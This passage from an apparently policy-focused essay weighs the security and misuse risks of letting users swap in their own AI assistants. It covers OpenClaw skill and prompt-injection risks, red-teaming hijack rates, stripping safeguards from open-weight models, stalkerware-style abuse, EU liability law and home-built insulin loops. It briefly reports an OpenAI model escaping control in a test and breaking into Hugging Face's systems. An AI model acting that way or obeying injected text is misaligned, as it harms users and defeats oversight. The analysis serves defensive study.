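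It is hard to tell how many skills are dangerous. Xiong and Zhang found that 85 percent of the skills they could read mentioned some privileged action, most often running commands or using the network. That alone is not alarming, since a skill that could do neither would often be useless. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26 percent of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability, but many of these may be honest mistakes.

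Users get little help in deciding which skills to trust. By June, 78 percent of listings had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub displays the results of three automated scanners. Of the 61,990 skills that all three covered, at least one scanner had flagged 24,148, but all three had flagged only 446.

To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22 percent. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates come from a small pool of skills that had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The scanners also raise false alarms. In one month, ClawHub's team handled about 460 appeals from authors whose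 skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious, according to Steinberger's post for OpenClaw.

An owner can avoid most of this risk by not installing skills from strangers, but would then lose much of what makes OpenClaw more flexible than a vendor's assistant.

### Flaws, exposed servers and repairs

OpenClaw's own code also had many flaws. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the project had published 73 security advisories by mid-February, 15 of them for flaws found by the security company AISLE. From 10 January to 30 April, the project received 1,309 reports, of which it published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. Reporters had labelled 109 of the 1,309 reports critical, and the project published only 14 of those.

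Steinberger, who gives these totals, uses them to argue that outsiders exaggerate the danger. He is probably right that many of the reports were worthless, because other open-source projects have had the same problem. But 535 valid reports in 110 days is nearly five a day, which is a lot for software that can read its owner's email.

Some of the flaws were serious. In February, Oasis Security reported that a malicious web page could take control of OpenClaw on a visitor's computer without any further action by the visitor. Even people who had never exposed their assistant to the internet were vulnerable. The project released a fix within a day.

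Many other users had exposed their OpenClaw servers to the internet. clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) describes four flaws that Cyera disclosed in April, one of which scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The project had fixed all four by late May. The figure of 245,000 is uncertain because the site is anonymous, and an exposed server has not necessarily been breached. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine. The ready-made container versions, which people often use on rented servers, accept outside connections by default, and their owners have to add a password or similar protection.

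In March, China responded to the risks by restricting the use of OpenClaw at banks and state agencies. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries, led by Australia's, later issued joint guidance that classed autonomous agent software as a critical route for attacks in 2026, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

A foundation now runs OpenClaw, and OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent have contributed money, staff or tools. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, so the best-known alternative to vendors' assistants now depends partly on a vendor. In September ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 flaws. Two were high-severity and none was critical, and the project had already released fixes. Five days later OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another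 high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the component that connects OpenClaw to Slack.

By December 2026 OpenClaw was much safer than it had been in January, but some of its defaults still favoured convenience over security. When version 2.0 came out on 30 August, The Register criticised it for leaving the sandbox off and storing passwords unencrypted. Owners can also weaken the protections themselves. In February the paper *Agents of Chaos* described serious failures in six OpenClaw agents that 20 researchers had attacked for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but any owner can make the same changes to save time.

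### Why prompt injection has no simple patch

Developers cannot repair prompt injection the way they repair a missing permission check, because it exploits how language models work. Most software uses strict rules to separate commands from data, but a language model receives its user's request, the harness's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of words. The harness can label the web page as outside material, and developers can train the model not to obey such material, but neither measure guarantees that it won't.

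The damage depends on what else the assistant can do. An attacker who wants to steal information needs an assistant that reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send something out. Removing any one of these abilities makes the theft much harder. But the dentist errand needs all three, because the assistant has to read the booking page, search the calendar and contacts, and send a message.

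The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* gives success rates from what appears to be the same contest, ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful act and hid it from the user, so agents probably carried out harmful acts more often than these rates indicate.

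Even a low rate leaves some risk for an assistant that reads all day. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 200 attacks will succeed. At 8.5 percent, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten will. Most people will not receive 200 skilled attacks, but a criminal can send the same message to thousands of assistants.

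### How well open-weight models resist

In September 2025, open-weight models looked much less secure than vendors' models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran three DeepSeek models from downloaded weights and compared them with American models. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the leading American models. In the simulated attacks, DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

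The gap had narrowed by July 2026, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI placed attacks in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This test used only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is limited evidence for ranking the models.

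CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, however, and most people would not run it at home. They are more likely to choose something like the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that an Android Authority writer connected to OpenClaw on an ageing gaming PC. That model performed ordinary tasks well but was especially susceptible to prompt injection. This was one journalist's trial, but the OpenClaw project also tells owners not to use small or older models for any assistant that has tools or reads untrusted text.

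This is a serious problem for the privacy argument. A small local model keeps conversations away from a vendor, but it may also be the easiest to trick into sending them to a criminal. Someone with an ordinary laptop may have to choose between a cloud model that resists attack better and a local one that shares less data by design.

Some arrangements reduce the conflict. A model with no tools can read the dentist's web page and pass a summary to the model that can act, which makes hidden text less likely to reach the second model. The harness can also protect users, whichever model they choose, by enforcing limits that no model can override, such as sending messages only to the sister and a few other approved people, or asking the owner before sending anything. CAISI found that resistance did not rise uniformly with capability across the models in the competition, which suggests that better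 training could make small models more resistant.

### Who installs the fix

One safety argument against self-run assistants is that a vendor can fix a fault for everyone overnight, while a self-run assistant stays vulnerable until its owner acts. OpenAI, for example, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. An OpenClaw owner has to learn that a fix exists, find time to install it and risk breaking something else.

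Version 2.0, for example, contained the fixes from the Trail of Bits audit but also changed how OpenClaw stores past sessions. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) advised owners to back up before upgrading. The project also added the fixes to an older version that it maintains for people who want few changes, which helped owners who knew about it.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that many owners will be late to install security fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Publishing a fix can increase the danger for those who wait, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

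If Anthropic trains Claude to resist a new kind of attack, OpenClaw users who rely on Claude can benefit without doing anything, even if their harness is out of date. Users who run a downloaded model are left with its weaknesses until they replace the file.

The usual reply is that central updates spread faults just as quickly. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people reached ChatGPT's users within two days. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Updates can also carry attacks. In 2020 around 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which hackers had hidden a back door. Owners who waited a few weeks before updating would have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, but probably not the SolarWinds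 attack, which went unnoticed for months.

For most people, missing updates is probably riskier than getting a bad one. Bad updates are rare and vendors have strong reasons to correct them, while unpatched flaws accumulate. But users can get quick fixes without giving up control. They can choose their own supplier and let it install security fixes automatically, with the option to delay or reverse them, as people who use Firefox or Linux already do. The need for safety updates is therefore a strong reason not to expect ordinary people to maintain a collection of parts, but a much weaker reason to keep them from choosing a well-maintained alternative.

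### Who must patch under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this a legal duty. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features, so owners would not face the kind of choice that OpenClaw 2.0 presented. Where appropriate, products must install these security updates automatically by default but let users opt out. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

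The act mostly exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use counts as a "steward", with lighter duties. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some exploited flaws, but it faces no fines. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably a steward. A company that sells a device with OpenClaw inside counts as an ordinary manufacturer and must deal with flaws in the whole product, including the open-source parts.

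When someone replaces a component, responsibility depends on whether they then supply the result to others. A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affected, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A person who changes the model on their own phone doesn't take on these duties. The phone's maker must still patch the phone, and anyone who supplies the replacement model commercially must patch it. If the replacement is a hobby project, nobody has a legal duty to fix it.

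### Who pays when something goes wrong

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software such as AI systems and cloud programs. EU countries must apply it to products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their loss, but they need not prove that its maker was careless. A court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the loss if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers remain responsible for the safety of software while they control its updates, so they can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security fix. They are not liable on that ground if they supplied the fix and the owner did not install it.

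The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. The owner of a hijacked assistant might therefore have a claim if it deleted family photos, but would have to rely on other laws if it emptied a bank account or forwarded private messages to a stranger.

A right to substitute raises the question of whether the host is liable for harm caused by a model it didn't choose. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for a component that it supplied or agreed to, but under the recitals, making a connection technically possible does not count as agreement. Google or Apple could therefore open an interface without becoming liable for every model that people connect to it, though they would still be liable for defects in the interface itself. The table shows how the two laws would probably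 apply once both are in force.

| Situation | Who must supply security fixes | Who may owe compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps the phone maker's assistant | The phone maker | The phone maker |
| A company sells a device with OpenClaw built in | That company | That company |
| The user installs another company's assistant | Each company for its own product | The company whose product was defective, or both |
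| The user installs a non-commercial harness and model | The phone maker for the phone, and nobody for the rest | The phone maker, but only for a defect in the phone |

The user in the last row has the most freedom and the least protection. The directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, and a private user who changes their own device does not become its manufacturer. If the assistant harms the sister, for example by sending her a malicious file, she may have a claim against her brother under ordinary negligence law, but she would have to prove that he was careless. It is less clear who counts as non-commercial. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially, and courts will probably have to decide.

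Proof will also be difficult when several suppliers are involved. A hijacking may succeed because the model followed instructions in hidden text, the harness allowed the action without approval and the phone displayed no warning. If several suppliers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the suppliers can divide the cost among themselves. A log of the assistant's actions would help show what failed.

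In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer. The sister could benefit from such a rule, but her brother, as the user, might not. The rule also fits open-weight models poorly, because a developer cannot update the copies on other people's computers or control which harness they use. If developers remained liable for every copy, some would stop publishing weights. A narrower rule could make them responsible for the model as they released it and for publishing a corrected version when they learn of a serious fault.

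## Misuse of open-weight models and what a substitution right would add

A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one. This is a serious argument against releasing the weights of dangerous models, but a weaker one against a right to substitute, because people can download the weights without that right. The right would give the model access to a phone and make it easier to replace the vendor's model. A professional criminal would gain little from either, but an abusive partner or a child could gain a lot.

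### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

A hosted assistant asked to write a text message that impersonates a bank may refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, a separate filter may block the request or the reply. The vendor can also notice a suspicious pattern across many requests, close the customer's account and fix the weakness for all users.

The training is the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the others require control over access to the model. People who run their own copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nobody else sees their requests, and the developer can't recall the copy.

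The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, adds that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. Websites that host models can also take down versions modified for harmful purposes. This deters many casual misusers, although determined people can find copies elsewhere.

Hosted models have weak safeguards too. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help beyond what a web search would provide. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, were the safest. Whether a model was open or closed did not explain the differences well, but two models with deliberately removed safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The pilot covered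 only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation has identified, and allowed no follow-up questions.

Strict safeguards can also block legitimate work. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of control during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their safety filters blocked the analysis. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, according to Zhang (2026) in *特稿丨开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

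### How attackers use open models

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. Attackers combine software built to test a network's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some therefore use closed models through stolen or resold access.

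The NCSC found that these attackers work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are "new or novel". Their tools are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

AISI's tests help explain why open models appeal to attackers. In a simulated attack on a company network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's model did worse. Across all of AISI's tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The models' safeguards hardly interfered, though AISI had not removed them. But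 the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack.

The NCSC's view that the attacks are faster but not new may not hold for long. On 1 December it described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models stay as far behind the leading models as they are now, people could download models with similar abilities by about mid-2027.

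### Safeguards that survive retraining

Retraining easily removes most safeguards because a model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological weapons.

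The filter worked in up to two stages:

1. **Keywords.** A program looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. More than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks.
2. **Classification.** A small language model read the flagged documents and removed those it judged dangerous. This saved harmless biology texts that happened to use the same words.

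The strictest filter skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge tests, but much worse on questions about the filtered subject.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on relevant texts. A few hundred steps of retraining can usually undo earlier safeguards, but the filtered models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They also stayed safe after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the same retraining quickly undid a safeguard added after training. People who retrain a personal assistant on their own emails could accidentally remove that kind of safeguard.

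Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the models could then answer questions about it, as an assistant with a search tool might do with a web page. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, helped against this. But no combination of safeguards held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model.

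The evidence has other limits. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and answered mostly multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stood in for dangerous ones. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although good training material may be hard to obtain. Their test collection cost its creators more than $200,000.

Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for harmful behaviour in general, and this limit matters most for a right to substitute. In studies that filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. Filtering could make it safer to publish weights, but it would do almost nothing to prevent stalking, because a model needs no specialised knowledge to read someone's messages and report what they say.

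### What the right adds to a download

Some experts judge open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same comparison works for a substitution right. Someone with a computer can already download a model, remove its safeguards and connect it to their files and accounts, and the right would not give them a better model.

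A substitution right would change what an open-weight model can do on a phone, where the platform restricts access. An assistant with the access that Gemini or Siri AI has can read messages, see the screen and act in the owner's accounts. Some of this is already possible on Android through the accessibility service, which lets apps for disabled people read the screen and press buttons. Criminals and spyware makers have abused it for years. Ordinary iPhone apps have no equivalent, so the right would add more risk on iPhones.

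A substitution right would also make it easier to set up an unmonitored assistant. Doing so now takes some technical skill, which stops many people who would misuse one only if it were convenient. A settings page that accepts any model would remove most of that obstacle. The change would matter most for people acting on jealousy or curiosity, and least for skilled criminals, who can already do the setup themselves.

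### A criminal on their own device

A fraudster who wants to hold hundreds of conversations with victims at once can already run a model on a computer, connect it to messaging accounts and operate simulated phones. A criminal group can also modify phones it owns to remove the maker's restrictions. The attackers the NCSC describes do not need a phone assistant.

A right to substitute might make this misuse slightly more convenient. A messaging company could also find approved automation on a real phone harder to distinguish from normal use than activity from a simulated phone. But whichever model wrote the messages, the company can still limit how many strangers an account contacts and close accounts that victims report.

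The added risk from this person is therefore small. Requiring a certificate or a confirmation before each message would not reduce it much, because the phone's owner can approve their own requests or use a different machine.

### An abusive partner on someone else's device

An abusive partner often knows the victim's passcode and has time alone with the phone. For "A Stalker's Paradise" (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues interviewed 89 survivors of abuse and professionals who work with them, and found that many abusers need no technical skill because they use ordinary features of the victim's devices and accounts. Others install spyware, or "stalkerware", which the security company Kaspersky found on the phones of about 31,000 of its users in 2023. Most victims probably don't use Kaspersky's products.

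An abuser with the victim's passcode can already read her messages or turn on location sharing. An assistant with broad access would save the abuser the work of reading everything. It could monitor months of conversations for any mention of a lawyer or a new flat. If the victim's sister offered her a place to stay, the abuser might know within minutes.

The assistant's behavior would also have an innocent explanation. A security scanner can flag an app that secretly copies messages, but many legitimate assistants will read messages and run in the background, so the scanner would have to identify who receives the results.

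The model's safeguards make little difference here. Summarising messages is a normal task, and even a carefully trained model can't detect whether the phone's owner asked for it. The danger comes from the harness, which controls where the summary goes, and from the host, which grants access. A rule that opened the phone to other companies' assistants but allowed only approved models would leave most of this risk in place.

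This is the most serious of the three cases because the freedom that puts the victim at risk does not benefit her. If the right belongs to "the user", the definition of that term has to distinguish the phone's owner from whoever is holding it.

### A child avoiding a vendor's protections

Vendors have added protections for young users, partly because of lawsuits. Since September 2025 parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's, restrict some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

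A 13-year-old who replaces the vendor's model loses these protections unless the new harness has its own. The replacement might discuss sex or self-harm without restriction, and nobody would receive an alert. A local model also works offline, so a filter on the home's internet connection can't block it.

A child can already find an unfiltered chatbot on a website or install one on a family computer. Vendors' protections also fail. In January 2026, several governments investigated xAI after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children. But a substitution right would make the unprotected option easier to reach and put it on the device a child uses most. Children would also need less skill than other misusers, because they could choose a model whose safeguards somebody else had removed.

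Some parents would use the substitution right to make a child's phone safer. They could install a model that helps with homework but refuses to play a romantic partner, or keep the child's questions away from an advertising company. A ban on substitution for everyone under 18 would also prevent this.

### Conditions that could reduce the risk

**Permissions tied to actions** would let the host restrict what an assistant does without judging its model. Texting the sister about the dentist could require one confirmation, while copying a year of messages to a new number could require the owner's fingerprint. The same rules should apply to the vendor's assistant, or the host could use them to hold back competitors. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) proposes similar limits for local models, enforced from outside the model by "configurable safe runtime environments". But people with full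 control of their computer can remove those limits too.

Confirmations also fail if the abuser is holding the phone. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, for example, requires a face or fingerprint scan for some sensitive changes and adds an hour's delay for others. But its standard setting relaxes these checks at familiar places such as home, where a live-in partner is usually present too.

Repeated notices would be more useful. The phone could show which assistant can read messages and who receives information from it, at irregular times over several weeks, so that the owner would probably see at least one notice while alone. She should be able to cut off access without the phone immediately alerting the abuser, because support organisations warn that suddenly removing spyware can provoke violence. Apple's Safety Check, which lets people review and stop sharing their information, could also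 cover assistants.

**Limits on children's devices** are the easiest condition to add. Apple and Google already let parents approve the apps a child installs, and changing the model could require the same approval. This would protect only children whose parents have set up the controls. Abusers can use family accounts to manage another adult's phone, so the controls should be obvious to the phone's user and easy for an adult to remove.

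**Certification for a few powers** could cover assistants that watch the screen or listen continuously in the background. The Android order exempts this live access, although it is among the most useful powers for an abuser. If users can bypass certification, a day's delay and a visible notice would give the victim a chance to discover the assistant. The certifier should examine where the harness sends data, since approving the model would not establish where the data goes.

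| Condition | Criminal on their own phone | Abusive partner on the victim's phone | Child on their own phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | Almost no effect | Little effect at setup, more if notices continue | Little effect unless a parent confirms |
| Parental approval of a new model | No effect | No effect, and abusers can misuse family controls | Strong effect where parents use the controls |
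| Certification of background access | Little effect, because other devices are available | Useful if the owner can see any bypass | Some effect on monitoring, little on harmful conversations |

No one has tested these conditions with AI assistants, so the table lists predictions. Regulators could test some of these predictions with survivors and families before extending access to every phone.

### Should governments restrict the weights instead?

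Many technology companies consider restrictions on open weights premature. A letter of 24 July 2026 argues that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter's release, but Anthropic did not.

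Anthropic also opposes a blanket ban, but its chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" and suggested safety tests for all powerful models, Semafor reports. Masnick thinks Anthropic's conditions would remove most of what makes open models valuable. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

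A more practical objection to restrictions is that the capability is already available. A June 2026 article in Lawfare describes freely available models as extremely useful for organising various parts of a cyberattack. Restrictions can't recall those models, but they could delay more dangerous ones. Even a few months' delay would give defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

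Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own safeguards before releasing a model's weights, and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, he favours "a controlled release or none". He still considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI. Testing each model this way seems better than banning all open weights, because a model that can summarise emails but cannot plan a serious attack could still be released openly.

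Such a policy is compatible with a right to substitute. The models that worry security agencies most are far too large for a phone. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A government could restrict future releases of that size and still let people install a model with 8 billion parameters. Refusing the right would not stop attackers from running Kimi K3 in a data centre.

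The choice becomes harder if the right also covers models on rented servers, which could connect a phone to a very capable model without safeguards. Hadley wants hosting companies to check customers who run such models at scale, but a private service that cannot read its users' requests can't monitor them for misuse. The service could run filters inside the protected server, where no employee sees the text, and let outsiders verify that the filters are there. Users would keep their privacy from the company, but the filters would limit what they could do with the model.

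A substitution right probably adds little to the risk from skilled criminals today. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Phone-sized models will improve, and an assistant that now loses track of a long task may later manage someone's accounts for weeks. Regulators should therefore review the conditions on access as these models improve, even if the phone's permissions stay the same.

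## Insulin pumps and cars in which users replaced the maker's control software

No regulator has yet tested such conditions on phones, but people have already replaced the control software in products where a serious error could kill someone. Since about 2013, some people with type 1 diabetes have let their own algorithm decide how much insulin a pump delivers. Since 2016, some drivers have let an open-source program called openpilot steer their cars. Both remain in use, largely because other components limit what the new software can do. An assistant that handles email and payments has only some of that protection.

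### How a home-built insulin loop works

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Patients have to supply it themselves, and too much can be lethal. Many wear a sensor that estimates their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin at a steady background rate, with larger doses at meals. In 2013, the two devices did not yet work together the way many patients wanted. Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and other members of the diabetes community built a program that connected them, several years before comparable commercial products were available (O'Donnell and Quigley, 2026, in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*).

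They published the method as OpenAPS. Loop, for the iPhone, and AndroidAPS followed. About every five minutes, the original OpenAPS algorithm reads the sensor, asks the pump what it has recently delivered and estimates where blood sugar is heading:

expected blood sugar = current blood sugar − (insulin sensitivity × insulin still active)

Suppose the sensor reads 180 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers this person's blood sugar by 40, and one unit is still active. The expected level is 140. If the target is 110, the person needs another 0.75 units, so the program raises the background rate by 1.5 units an hour for the next half hour. If the expected level is below the target, the program lowers the rate or stops delivery.

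The first patients could do this only because some older Medtronic pumps accepted remote commands without checking who sent them. That was also a security flaw, and Medtronic recalled several of those models in 2019. Loop later added support for the Omnipod, a newer pump, after volunteers worked out how to communicate with it.

### What the trials found

The best evidence comes from the CREATE trial, which Mercedes Burnside and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. They randomly assigned 97 people aged 7 to 70 to two groups for 24 weeks. One group of 44 used a modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm, and the other 53 used a sensor and a pump but adjusted their own doses.

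With the open-source system, average time in the target glucose range (70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 61.2 to 71.2 percent, while in the control group it fell from 57.7 to 54.5 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day (Medical Xpress, *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range*, 2022). No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from too little insulin. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

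The trial was too small to rule out rare accidents. The open-source group had only about 20 person-years of use, and zero events in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 person-years. The control group also had no automation, so the result does not show that patients' software is better than a manufacturer's. According to an editorial on the trial, quoted in Drug Topics' *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery Systems May Lead to Glycemic Control Improvement*, people usually keep their glucose in the target range 70 to 75 percent of the time, whichever device or algorithm they use.

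In a 24-week continuation, the control group also switched to the open-source system, and most participants changed to a different pump. The benefit persisted and did not depend on the pump. This is encouraging for replacing a maker's control software, because the algorithm worked with more than one maker's hardware.

A study of Loop was larger but had no control group. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users for six months without telling them how to use it. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Participants had 51 confirmed episodes of severe low blood sugar, one of which the researchers attributed to Loop. The rate of these episodes fell from 181 to 18.7 per 100 person-years, but the real improvement was probably smaller, because people reported the earlier episodes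 from memory. The later rate was still higher than in trials of other automated systems, possibly because weekly questionnaires caught more episodes or because these users were already at higher risk.

In September 2026, Hejla, Hawke and colleagues published *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, which compared the records of 198 young people in British Columbia, 143 using open-source systems and 55 using a commercial one. One person in each group had an episode of severely low blood sugar. After 18 months, both groups spent about 62 percent of the time in the target range, but only 63 people still had data.

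Results also depend on the algorithm. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* tested AndroidAPS and Loop without entering the animals' meals into either program. The pigs' glucose was in range 58 percent of the time with AndroidAPS and 35 percent with Loop, which normally relies on its user to enter meals. Software that works well in the conditions it was designed for can do badly when a user changes them.

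### The regulator's warning and its approval

In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after one user had an accidental insulin overdose and needed medical care. *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the patient survived, and that the parts of home-built systems generally have approval but nobody has tested them together for the agency. Medical Device Network reports that unauthorised software was converting the sensor's signal into glucose values. The dosing system received repeated false high readings and kept delivering insulin in response. A limit on each dose only partly protects against this kind of fault, because every dose can look reasonable given the reading.

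The FDA also accused some manufacturers of illegally selling unauthorised devices, but it did not threaten patients who built their own. It advised these patients to use parts it had authorised to work together, and it was already creating separate categories for such parts. According to Tidepool, a non-profit that develops diabetes software, one category covers pumps that accept outside controllers, another sensors accurate enough for dosing, and a third the algorithm.

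Tidepool took Loop through this process. It announced the project in 2018 and applied by the end of 2020, and the FDA cleared the resulting app in January 2023, according to Stanford Health Care. Tidepool had planned to use the data from Lum and colleagues' study to support its application. The American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) describes the app as prescription-only and for people aged six and over. Tidepool, quoted by T1D Exchange, says it can add new pumps and sensors without another application if it follows steps agreed with the FDA.

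But when the FDA cleared the app, no pump on the market worked with it. Medtronic and Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, had been development partners but were no longer involved at launch, MedTech Dive reported. Insulet was selling its own automated system. O'Donnell and Quigley identify a later pump, Twiist, as the first to integrate Tidepool's algorithm. Its maker, a new entrant, did not have to develop its own.

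The FDA can approve an algorithm separately from the pump. For the Android certificates, this suggests that a regulator could also certify a model separately from a harness, as long as it defines what each must do. However, approval was of little use while pump makers could refuse access. The European order does require Google to open the phone, but it has not settled whether a user may change the model inside a certified assistant.

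### A neural network in place of lane-keeping

Many cars can hold their lane and keep a set distance from the car in front while the driver watches the road. openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, replaces the software that does this. The user mounts a small device with cameras on the windscreen. A neural network uses the video to predict the path a driver would take, and other software turns that path into steering commands. The device blocks the steering messages from the car's own lane-keeping system and sends its own, as optskug's *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation* explains.

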